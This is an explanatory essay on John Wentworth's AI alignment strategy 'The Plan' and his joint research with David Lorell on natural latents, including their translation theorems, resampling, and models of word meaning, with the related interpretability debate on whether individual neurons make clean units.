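# David Lorell's part in John Wentworth's "The Plan" updates, 2023–2024

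## What is The Plan, and what part does David Lorell have in it?

"The Plan" is John Wentworth's name for his strategy for AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Wentworth is a researcher who publishes mostly on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment theory first appears. Near the end of each year he posts about the strategy and the progress of the research. The series began with *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021). An update followed in 2022, and *The Plan − 2023 Version* (Wentworth, 2023), published on 30 December 2023, restated the strategy in full. The post of 31 December 2024 is much shorter. Wentworth explains in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that he wrote the 2024 and 2025 posts as updates to the 2023 version, so the argument itself is in that version. From 2023 on, the posts describe joint research by Wentworth and David Lorell.

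Most of that research concerns concepts. Every mind or model represents the world using some set of concepts or variables, called its ontology. Some of these are latent variables, which can't be observed directly but help explain what can. For example, a person sees green patches and rough brown texture, and the latent variable "tree" explains why they appear together. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would come to use because of the structure of their shared environment.

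Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer's uncertainty grows exponentially. After a short time, nothing the observer knew at the start helps to predict the gas, except the quantities that collisions don't change: the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. Any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent, starts with some uncertainty, so all of them do best to summarise the gas by these same few numbers.

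The gas is an easy case, but The Plan depends on trees, cars and the things people value working in roughly the same way. A commenter under the 2025 update doubts that "love" and "humor" do, since they may be natural concepts only for a mind built like a human one.

### The steps

In 2021 The Plan had two working steps. The first was to clear up the field's basic confusions about agency, or what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. The second was "ambitious value learning", which meant building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. The 2023 version keeps the first step, though it now mentions abstraction alongside agency, and changes what follows.

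That route depends on interpretability, research that tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network represent or do. Once researchers understand abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably, they look through an AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target, meaning a worthwhile goal that those concepts can express. Then they "retarget the search". This step relies on the assumption that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and finds ways to reach it. If so, engineers could make the chosen target the goal of that process, and the AI would use its existing abilities to pursue it.

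Wentworth calls this the "median happy trajectory" and does not optimise for it in particular. He works on "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that block progress on many routes at once. He gives the example of someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, who cannot know which design will succeed but would benefit from quick prototyping and good ways of seeing fields and charge densities with nearly all of them. He infers that a problem that blocks every route one has thought of will probably also block the routes one hasn't, including the one people end up taking.

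Wentworth's candidate is abstraction, and he argues for it by going through approaches that have little else in common. In the theory of agents embedded in their environment, one might want a test that picks out, in a low-level physics simulation, anything that robustly copies itself, as a bacterium does. Wentworth reckons that about 80% of the difficulty is in stating what makes one thing a copy of another. Another example is a person who wants the tree they planted to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. "The tree" is a latent variable in that person's head, and nobody has a general way to map it onto the structure in the garden. For people who think alignment needs better philosophy first, he adds that something like 60–80% of (analytic) philosophy consists of finding precise versions of intuitive concepts. These percentages are rough impressions, but the argument only requires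 that the same problem recur across approaches. His case for that is fairly convincing, although he chose the approaches himself.

### Who chooses the units?

Wentworth discusses interpretability in the most detail. He asks the reader to imagine carrying out The Plan with roughly the technique of ROME, a 2022 method for rewriting single facts stored in a language model. A researcher looks in the network's weights or activations for a low-rank component, a simple pattern that a few directions can describe, which seems to match a human concept. The researcher then edits the concept by adding a low-rank adjustment. According to Wentworth, this does not work robustly because the components turn out to be polysemantic. Each one mixes several unrelated things, so an edit aimed at one of those things would disturb the others.

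Wentworth argues that researchers chose neurons, low-rank components and directions in activation space as a network's natural units of meaning because they are easy to measure. His slogan for the objection is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". He holds that the problem determines where it can be divided, and that finding the divisions takes work. He illustrates this with an office example from a conversation with colleagues. A manager splits a project between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets, and has them consult each other only about floor space. The widget team then plans to install a giant resonator that will shake the whole building, and the plan passes the check because it takes up no extra floor space.

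Wentworth used to think that the world was too complicated for clean units to exist. Part of his answer is that approximate units are good enough, provided that they stay approximately right everywhere. Let U be what someone truly wants and V a stand-in that never differs from U by more than ε. If y is the best option according to V and x the best according to U, then U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ U(x) − 2ε, so optimising the stand-in loses at most 2ε. Disasters come from stand-ins that fail completely in some region, like the Soviet quota for the number of nails, which a factory could meet by making useless tacks. He also gives mutual information, a measure from information theory, as an example of a concept with a robust definition. A device whose radio leakage has zero correlation with its internal signals may still reveal them through subtler statistics, but zero mutual information rules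 out any leak through that channel. The example doesn't show that "human" or "healthy" has a robust definition.

Work from 2026 bears on one of his examples, the neuron. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from the view he relied on, that neurons are polysemantic. But in January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do, which are second networks that researchers train to break activity into cleaner features. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B, roughly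 90% of these "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata stresses that the figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's answer as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It responds to seemingly unrelated inputs but has a single effect on the output. They found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

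These results weaken Wentworth's evidence more than his principle. He treated polysemanticity as a sign of a badly chosen unit, but much of the polysemanticity seen in neurons now appears to have come from weak tools and from looking only at inputs. Still, researchers found out whether neurons were the right unit by looking rather than assuming it, as he had asked, and he had allowed in 2023 that some units were probably better than others. The findings also help him answer the worry about endless complexity.

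They also leave much of Wentworth's problem unsolved. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a small ROME-style edit is no easier than before. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, although the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% with size. Wentworth's problem also has a human side. A short English label for a neuron is useful only if what the label means to its reader robustly matches what the neuron tracks. He would like that side of the translation to be mathematical as well.

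### Two prongs and a theorem

The research programme has two prongs. The first is to look for the structures in an environment that make certain abstractions natural. For example, chaos makes energy a natural abstraction for a gas. The second is to look for the structures in a trained or evolved system that serve as its natural units of representation. In 2025 Wentworth names these the "territory-first" and "mind-first" prongs. His joint work with Lorell on natural latents, which are variables that summarise what the parts of a system share, belongs to the territory-first prong.

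Wentworth's best guess for the mind side in 2023 was singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the shape of a network's loss landscape (its error as a function of its weights) governs what it learns. Other people were already developing it. A commenter under the 2025 update objects that the basic theory describes Bayesian learning, which in effect considers every possible setting of the weights, while real networks learn by small local steps. The commenter argues that such steps are practically unable to reach a solution made of a thousand parts that do nothing until all are in place, however favourable its place in the landscape. The commenter still considers the theory a useful first picture. Wentworth had said only that it has the right conceptual picture and that he was not convinced of all its definitions.

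The hope is that the prongs meet in what Wentworth calls a "grand theorem", which would show that certain structures in any system under selection pressure, whether from evolution or training, tend to end up "syncing up" with natural abstractions in the environment. If that held for both brains and neural networks, their structures would be tied to the same things in the world, which could then be used to translate between them. Interpretability researchers could use the theorem to work out which units to look for and what those units represent. The theorem would also make possible an instrument he calls a "pragmascope". Its user would train a network on some environment, find the structures the theorem describes, and translate them into a standard form that people can read. The result would measure what counts as "a thing" in that environment.

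No such theorem exists yet. At the end of 2025, Wentworth still described the mind side as wide open. He also warns that theorists can choose the ontology as easily as experimenters can, usually by adopting an ad hoc mathematical definition too early.

Even if the theorem is proved, the last step, retargeting a search to human values, could fail. A commenter under the 2025 update calls the idea nonsensical because values are spread through a mind in habits, drives, principles and ways of reconciling them, so replacing them with something precise would be about as hard as writing a new mind. As a test, the commenter asks what small edit would make a person prove the Riemann hypothesis (unproved at the time), print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life there, themselves included. Making the person enjoy number theory would not be enough. Neither would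 a false memory of having promised to do it, because the person's other values would keep conflicting with the promise.

Another commenter replies that people can imagine having quite different goals and plan for them almost as well as for their own. So the ability to plan can be separated, at least briefly, from the goals being pursued. General problem-solvers also break a problem into subproblems and apply the same machinery to each, which means something in them constantly redirects that machinery. An edit might be able to control that process.

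The objector accepts this for short stretches, perhaps ten minutes, but denies it for long ones. A clever person alone on an island for fifty years, edited to work on one problem in number theory, would make progress only if they were free to ask which questions are worth pursuing. Sooner or later, that freedom would lead them to ask "why am I working on this?", and an edit that blocked the question would damage their thinking. After some hours on the puzzle, the objector became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, though not about human values.

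The reply shows that planning can be redirected, but The Plan also needs the new goal to last, and the objector has the stronger argument on that point. Wentworth's 2023 text offers a partial fallback. He expects the theorem to get researchers past the main obstacle to powerful interpretability even if trained systems don't reliably develop general-purpose search.

### Lorell's part

The 2023 post is specific about how the two men work. From day to day they talk through how the mathematics would apply to test cases, and one set they often use is a simulated rigid object represented in four ways:

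- as connected particles that move around;
- as a field, a fixed grid of cells that light up wherever part of the object is;
- as a dynamic mesh, where the simulation now and then recomputes a new set of particles for the same object;
- as a field on a dynamic mesh, so that the cells themselves shift and change shape.

The object is the same in every version, though the low-level description differs. A theory of abstraction that identified the object in the first version but not in the third would be a theory about particles. Wentworth reports that talking through awkward cases like this usually shows him and Lorell what to change.

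When an idea seems workable, they code a toy version. They have tried ideas on the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule), an Ising model (a lattice of magnetic spins that influence their neighbours) and reaction-diffusion equations (which describe chemicals that spread and react). The coding takes days, and they spend most of their time by far on theory and talk. In late 2023 they also began trying the theory on an image generator.

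Lorell reviewed a draft of the 2023 post, and he is Wentworth's co-author on the papers about natural latents. The post also credits one opinion to "David", evidently Lorell, about a passage Wentworth quotes from an earlier discussion of his on why training an AI on human ratings could end in people's deaths. In that passage, training gets the AI to optimise for one of its internal concepts, and that concept then generalises differently from whatever the ratings were meant to represent. Lorell thinks the passage is unusually likely to leave both writer and reader wrongly convinced that the reader has understood it.

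Wentworth wrote the yearly posts himself. He says in 2025, "I (John) write a post on our plan", and his pronouns are a fair guide to whose view is whose. The views he states as "I" are his alone, including most of the case for abstraction as a bottleneck, the reading of polysemanticity, the guess about singular learning theory, and the odds and timelines. Lorell shares in what the posts or the joint papers attribute to both men or to him by name. "We" can be ambiguous, since Wentworth also uses it for himself and his readers, or for researchers at large, as in the slogan about ontology. It clearly means him and Lorell where he describes their daily work and their experiments, and where he presents natural latents as the most legible progress of 2023.

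## How do natural latents let one mind's concepts be translated into another's?

In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth lists three ways natural latents improve on the earlier mathematics of abstraction. They don't need infinite systems, they still work when their conditions hold only approximately, and they apply to any probabilistic model. The older results needed a graphical model, a diagram of which variables directly influence which.

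The older work relied on the Telephone Theorem, which concerns a chain of variables in which each one depends only on the one before, like people whispering a message down a line. The information that a variable carries about the start of the chain can never rise from one link to the next and can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off. In the limit, the remaining information passes from link to link without loss, and Wentworth identified abstractions with this information. But people use abstractions at finite distances. Critics pointed out in March 2023 that a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, while in another galaxy noise has drowned it out. A theorem about infinite distance therefore leaves out the gear's speed. Wentworth agreed and conceded that the finite case had turned out harder than he had expected.

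He also admits that the biggest thing still missing in 2023 was abstraction without uncertainty, as in pure mathematics, which he hoped category theorists would handle. The whole framework consists of statements about probabilities, so where nothing is uncertain, a latent has no information to summarise and an empty one meets every condition. A reader of the 2023 critique raised a related puzzle about the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a water bottle are on the floor, nobody can recover "three" by examining any one of them.

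### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell introduce the idea with an art project in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024). Alice draws random purple and green lines, copies only the green ones and sends the copy to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines contain everything the two finished pictures have in common and nothing else, which makes them a natural latent between the pictures.

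Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of the world and Λ a latent variable. Mediation means that the parts are independent once Λ is fixed:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

For someone who already has the green lines, the rest of Alice's picture is no help in predicting Bob's. Redundancy means that either part is enough to work out the latent, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

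Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, attach an error in bits to each. The mediation error is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL( P[X₁, X₂, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] · P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ] ) ≤ ε

With two parts, the mediation error equals the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error for each part is H(Λ | Xᵢ), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once Xᵢ is known, and it is at most ε.

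Mediation requires a latent to contain enough information, while redundancy limits how much it can contain. For two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium, the position and momentum of every molecule in one chunk would mediate between them, but this is far too much information to be redundant. A single bit for whether the gas is hotter than 50°C would be redundant but contain too little to mediate. If the gas is in a fixed container, its temperature approximately satisfies both conditions, because either chunk gives a precise estimate of it and, given the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about the other.

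### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

The translation result rests on one short theorem. If a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, then it determines any redundant latent Λ′, meaning one where Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For a fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two quantities are always equal, and equal quantities can be independent only if they don't vary. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

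The approximate version is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

To see where the terms come from, suppose someone knows Λ and then looks at X₁. They have at most ε_red bits of uncertainty left about Λ′. What X₁ revealed about Λ′ consists of at most ε_med bits that X₁ and X₂ share beyond Λ, and at most ε_red bits that can't be learned from X₂.

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias is a perfect mediator and ε_med is zero. The median of the first batch is the redundant latent. Carol can compute it exactly from the first batch, and she can nearly always guess it from the second unless the coin is close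 to fair. Her average uncertainty is 0.058 bits.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. The median is therefore seriously uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the possibilities, and in those cases the uncertainty is about one bit.

By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's true bias then has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy terms is zero and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. The median isn't itself a natural latent, though. After 900 heads in the first batch, Carol should expect about 900 in the second, but the median shows only that most flips were heads.

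### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, but Alice's explains them with a latent Λᴬ and Bob's with a latent Λᴮ. Each latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, as we would normally want from a model that explains how they are connected. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

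The "if" half follows at once from the theorem above. Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, so his determines hers.

The "only if" half holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a valid mediator because, once fixed, it has no uncertainty left to share with X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition.

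This half of the proof relies on an unusual case in which Bob's "concept" is a raw copy of half the data. Real minds compress what they see, so a weaker condition might be enough to guarantee translation between them. The paper claims the result only "absent further constraints" on Bob, which allows for this possibility.

Bob's latent is guaranteed to contain everything in Alice's, but it may contain more. If his is also natural, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information in different forms.

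*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) applies this to a neural network. Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and her latent is the die's bias. Bob's model is a large network that makes the same predictions through some tangled internal process. The parts are the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. If an interpretability researcher finds activations that mediate between the two parts, those activations must encode the bias, perhaps mixed with other things. If the researcher finds activations that can be estimated from either part alone, the bias must determine them. Activations that meet both conditions are the network's version of the bias.

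This gives researchers a way to check a candidate unit from any source. Wentworth had complained that they simply assumed their units, such as neurons and directions. The tool is modest, because Wentworth and Lorell expect everyday concepts such as cars, trees and rolling to need structures built from several latents, with different conditions on each.

The theorem also doesn't show that minds use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that many will. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system with limited capacity that predicts one part of the world from another should tend to keep it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so it suits a system that can't rely on any single input. They had already found a difficulty with the argument from limited capacity. The general properties of dogs include a consensus genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which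 nobody keeps in their head, yet people still organise their thinking around dogs. In 2024 they called the reason for this an open research question. The 2025 paper cites the success of merging separately trained neural networks as evidence that convergence happens anyway. That success suggests the networks have similar internals, but it doesn't test for mediation or redundancy.

### When there is nothing to translate

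Some systems have no natural latent. One example is three flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip is far too little data to estimate it. Any redundant latent would have to be recoverable from the first flip alone, so it could contain at most the result of that flip, which can't be determined from the other two.

The usual remedy is to choose bigger parts. With 1,000 coin flips, the first 500 and the last 500 each give a decent estimate of the bias. A single dog may have three legs, but two random sets of a thousand dogs will both show how many legs dogs usually have. Two large parts also keep the errors down, because the proven bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

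The conditions for an exact natural latent are demanding. In a probability table with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂, the nonzero cells must form separate blocks that share no rows or columns, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent inside each block. The latent is the label of the block. Even a tiny probability in a cell outside the blocks violates these conditions, so nearly all the interesting cases are approximate.

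Alice and Bob must also divide the world in the same way, and critics in 2023 gave a good example of why that matters. Two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it, so the position of each reveals which side the other is on. If the same pair is described by their centre of mass and the distance between them, that redundancy can vanish. Wentworth replied that physics is local, so any mind embedded in the world will divide it into local patches of space and time. One critic answered that physicists find the centre of mass a reasonable variable. The 2025 paper doesn't settle the dispute, but assumes that the agents can agree on some division. They needn't agree about anything outside X₁ and X₂, or have learned from the same sources.

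The critics' objection about computation also still applies in full. If Bob's latent determines Alice's, then a function from his to hers exists, but computing it may be infeasible. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse, even though the scrambled and unscrambled versions are equivalent in information theory. An interpretability researcher could therefore know that a network encodes the die's bias and still be unable to read it.

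### Noise in the latent

The definition of redundancy changed between 2023 and 2025. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) required only that X₁ and X₂ give the same information about Λ, even if neither determined its value. Suppose Alice's latent is the die's bias together with the result of an unrelated coin flip. Neither half of the data gives any information about the flip, so the latent meets this definition, but Bob can't reconstruct the flip. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a 2024 forerunner of the translation theorem, could show only that Alice's latent was a function of Bob's plus independent noise.

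Sometimes the noise is needed. The exact tally of 1,000 die rolls fails the 2023 post's conditions as a stand-in for the die's bias, because anyone who has the tally and 999 of the rolls can deduce the last one. A slightly blurred estimate of the bias meets the conditions, because the blurring removes the detail needed for that deduction.

In July 2024, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced the stricter version, in which each part must nearly determine the latent's value. Under this version, Alice's extra coin flip adds a full bit of error. In the forum version of the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell call their previous write-up "mediocre", mainly because the noisy definition added an ugly caveat to every result. They had known the strict definition was cleaner, but worried it might not be general enough to fit real systems.

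They conjectured that the strict definition loses little generality, because wherever a noisy natural latent exists, a strict one should exist with errors of similar size. They offered a bounty for a proof, and in 2025, after about four months of work, they announced their own. It used a resampling argument and gave errors about nine times as large, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. A year later they reported a new proof. The translation theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the 2025 paper uses the strict definition from the start.

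### Finding a latent by resampling

In all these examples someone guesses the latent and then checks it. In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell gave a way to construct one without guessing, in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. For each variable Xᵢ, draw a fresh value from its distribution given all the others:

X′ᵢ ~ P[Xᵢ | all Xⱼ with j ≠ i]

The new values together form the latent X′. If the variables are three batches of 500 rolls of the same die, replacing the first batch means sampling a plausible bias given the other two and generating 500 new rolls from it. The individual rolls change, but the bias stays nearly the same. Resampling thus preserves what the variables share and replaces the rest with new noise.

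They prove that X′ is "competitively optimal". If any good natural latent exists, the errors of X′ are at most a fixed multiple of that latent's errors, so if X′ has large errors, no very good natural latent exists. The multiples are 9 for one kind of error and 7 for another, which they call unaesthetic in the post. The proof needs at least three variables.

They tried the method on a hidden number with 24 noisy measurements. The hidden number mediates perfectly, but its redundancy error is 2.139 bits, because one measurement determines it much less precisely than all 24 do. For X′, the redundancy error was 2.131 bits and the mediation error about 0.001, both well within the theorem's loose limits. A redundancy error of 2.13 bits rules out only latents with both errors below about 0.13 bits, so a latent far better than the known one could still exist. One of the authors says in the comments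 that he once saw this sort of construction as the theory's central use, but now expects researchers will mostly find candidate signals by whatever method they like and test those.

### Agents who almost agree

So far Alice and Bob have made identical predictions. A day after the resampling post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) showed that a small difference between their predictions, as measured by KL divergence, doesn't guarantee a small difference between their latents.

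The counterexample is a cable that takes in a million bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. One agent is almost certain that the cable copies its input perfectly, and the other is almost certain that it is broken and outputs unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so roughly 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind. X₁ is a natural latent for the first agent, while the empty latent is natural for the second, who thinks the input and output share no information. Both latents meet their conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but the first contains a million bits of information about the cable and the second contains none.

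Some readers doubted that this was a defect. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change a scientist's concepts, and may need very few bits to do so. One reader suggested that a person undecided between two theories would keep a separate set of concepts for each rather than look for one latent to cover both. These replies make the example less alarming, but they don't give a bound for agents who nearly agree.

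Resampling is a partial solution. If both agents build their latents this way, the latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the cable. On 9 July Wentworth and Lorell added a proof that something similar holds in general. The proof's bound grows with the number of variables, and they describe it as mediocre.

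That August they proved a related result in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*. If a latent is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions, it is natural over each distribution in the mixture. They had been asking what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

The 2025 theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. In discussion of the paper, one of its authors confirmed that they have no similar allowance for differences in the predictions, and suggested that a version based on program length partly avoids the problem. A person's predictions will never exactly match an AI's, so the theorem applies to them only as an idealisation, and nobody has shown how much their predictions can differ before the theorem fails.

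## How did the 2024 work apply natural latents to the meaning of words?

At the end of 2023, in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth listed the problem of word meaning, which he called "reductive semantics", among the subproblems likely to follow the grand theorem. He coined the phrase because he thinks semantics, as linguists and computer scientists formalise it, misses what people ordinarily mean by "meaning". He guessed that most nouns refer to something like clusters in data from the physical world, and that other words refer to more elaborate things, such as clusters of trajectories.

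A year later, in *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth listed semantics among the things he and Lorell had already worked on, although nobody had proved the grand theorem. He claimed only that they had explained what kind of model they would ideally want and had applied a second version of natural latents to the same question. He doesn't say there why they took up the problem early, but they had given a reason that June in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024). Interpretability researchers need to translate a network's concepts into human ones, and nobody has a precise account of human concepts. Language is evidence about them, because a word is useful only if speaker and listener attach it to matching concepts. In the comments, Wentworth describes this as working backwards from language to concepts, which doesn't require a theory of how minds form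 concepts.

### What comes out of the box

Wentworth and Lorell now called the project interoperable semantics. Suppose Carol is telling a story and says "and then the fox jumped". Alice hears this and adds a jumping fox to her picture of events, so something in her brain has turned the words into mental content. They call this mechanism a magic box, and their first problem is to characterise what it can output. They model Alice's beliefs as probabilities over a set of variables, so the output must assign values to some of those variables.

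Bob hears the story too, and his box assigns values to variables in his own model, which may be organised quite differently from Alice's. The second problem is to explain what it means for Alice and Bob to agree about the fox. People mostly understand each other, so words must refer to mental content that has at least an approximate counterpart in other people's minds. Such content is called "interoperable".

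A commenter objected that the account fits sentences better than words. Alice can update on "the fox jumped", but if Carol just shouts "Ball!", Alice has no literal claim to update on. Wentworth and Lorell hope that once they know what single words can refer to, sentence meanings will usually be easy to build from word meanings, a step linguists already study. They don't work out how to do this.

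The way children learn words helps narrow down the first problem, because a child can learn a new word roughly correctly from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. Suppose a word could mean any yes-or-no function of what the child sees, and the child sees a million bits. There would be 2^1,000,000 possible scenes and, since a function can answer yes or no to each scene, 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. Picking out one function would take 2^1,000,000 bits of information, so the child would need vastly more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that there can't be many possible meanings.

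Another commenter pointed out that that doesn't quite follow, because the set of possible meanings could be immense if children and adults share expectations about which are likely. Someone told to meet a friend from Earth at "the moon" knows which moon to go to, though the galaxy has many. Wentworth accepted the point and said that what has to be small is the set of meanings with significant prior probability. The correction matters for The Plan because a child and a parent may share expectations both because they live in the same world and because they have the same kind of brain, while an AI shares only their world.

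Wentworth and Lorell want a class of variables that covers most everyday words, is small enough for a child to learn from, and allows some matching between minds. They would accept any plausible class that does this, even if it isn't the right one.

### Clusters of flowers

Their first attempt treats words as labels for clusters of similar things. Lorell tested it with off-the-shelf software on a classic dataset of about 150 iris flowers, each with four measurements. He ran the same clustering algorithm twice from different starting conditions, and the two trained models stand for Alice and Bob. If a word can refer to a cluster, then Alice's label for a flower should nearly determine Bob's, and vice versa.

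The test uses natural latents, with the cluster label as the latent and the four measurements as the parts. Mediation requires the measurements to be independent of one another within a cluster. Here the error is exactly zero, but only because the algorithm assumes that independence, whether or not real irises have it. Redundancy requires that an agent can still work out the label when ignoring any one measurement. This is a weaker demand than working it out from any one measurement alone. The errors, in bits, are small:

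| Measurement ignored | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |

Alice's redundancy errors add up to about 0.168 bits and Bob's to about 0.246. Each agent also has 0.099 bits of uncertainty about a flower's label even with all four measurements, since some flowers fall between clusters. Adding Alice's errors to both agents' 0.099 bits gives an upper bound of 0.366 bits on the uncertainty left in Alice's label once Bob's is known. Using Bob's errors instead gives a bound of 0.444 bits in the other direction. Wentworth and Lorell also estimated the uncertainty directly from the data and got 0.222 bits both ways. Each label has an entropy of about 1.57 bits, so knowing one agent's label removes roughly 86% of the uncertainty about the other's.

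The test was easy because Alice and Bob use the same method on the same measurements of the same flowers. But they don't meet the theorem's condition that both agents must predict new data alike, because their models give somewhat different probabilities for the next flower. The problem raised by the million-bit cable, how to allow for such differences, was still unsolved. The two bounds therefore don't strictly apply to these runs, so the measured 0.222 bits is compatible with the theory but can't confirm it.

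Cluster labels are easy to learn. Alice finds the clusters before she hears any words, so she needs only about one labelled flower from each to learn what the words mean. But the labels are not nearly rich enough for ordinary language. Alice and Bob also received the same four measurements, whereas real minds would have to choose their features, and someone would then have to show that those choices match. Wentworth would stop this regress at his earlier assumption that minds share local patches of space and time.

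### From a teacup to "teacup"

The second model is a sketch of how to start from that level. A simulation might store the position and orientation of every particle in a teacup at every moment. If the cup is rigid, most of this data is redundant, because it is enough to store the path of one reference particle (the trajectory) and every other particle's position and orientation relative to it (the geometry). With 1,000 particles, 1,000 moments and six numbers per particle at each moment, this reduces six million numbers to about 12,000.

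Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a rigid cup's geometry and its trajectory are both natural latents. The cup keeps its shape, so its geometry can be inferred from any one moment. If the cup moves randomly for long enough, its shape is also the only thing about its early state that helps to predict its much later state, so the geometry mediates between distant moments. For the trajectory, the parts are the paths of individual particles. The whole cup's motion can be inferred from any one path, and once that motion is known, one particle's path gives no further information about another's. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this second argument assumes the geometry is already known.

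So far this describes one cup, but the word "teacup" refers to a category, so they add a second stage in which Alice has many such local models and notices clusters among the shapes and among the motions. They guess that nouns for rigid objects typically refer to clusters of geometries, and verbs to clusters of trajectories, with "free fall" as their example. A reader reported that children seem to extend a new noun mainly to things of the same shape and pay less attention to material, which fits the guess for nouns.

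The authors acknowledge several gaps, the biggest being that they never say which features of a shape or motion the clustering should use. Their definition of geometry also fails when there is more than one object in the room, because it gives a single variable for all their shapes. The sketch doesn't cover adjectives, adverbs, or nouns for things that bend, and it contains no proofs. It also uses particles as its units, though the authors expect someone could rewrite it for a fixed grid of cells, as in their 2023 test cases.

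### Two inductors in a bar

Wentworth and Lorell rebuilt natural latents without probabilities in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (July 2024). A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that explains its observations with the shortest computer programs that produce them. In the paper's example, the customer and the bartender in a foreign bar are both inductors. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, then serves a drink that matches what the customer expected. They have agreed on a category from two examples. They could easily have failed if, for instance, the bartender sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer sorted them by colour.

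Let each drink be a string of data xᵢ. A string Λ describes what the drinks have in common, and a string φᵢ adds the details of drink i, so that a fixed computer given Λ and φᵢ outputs xᵢ. The two conditions now concern length:

- **Mediation:** Λ and all the φᵢ together are about as short as such a description of the whole set of drinks can be.
- **Redundancy:** for each drink, Λ and φᵢ together are about as short as such a description of that drink alone can be.

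If two drinks shared something that Λ left out, the description would have to include it twice, which would waste bits and violate mediation. If Λ included something irrelevant to drink 3, then describing drink 3 by way of Λ would waste bits and violate redundancy. The theorem parallels the probabilistic one. If Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′, then

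K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

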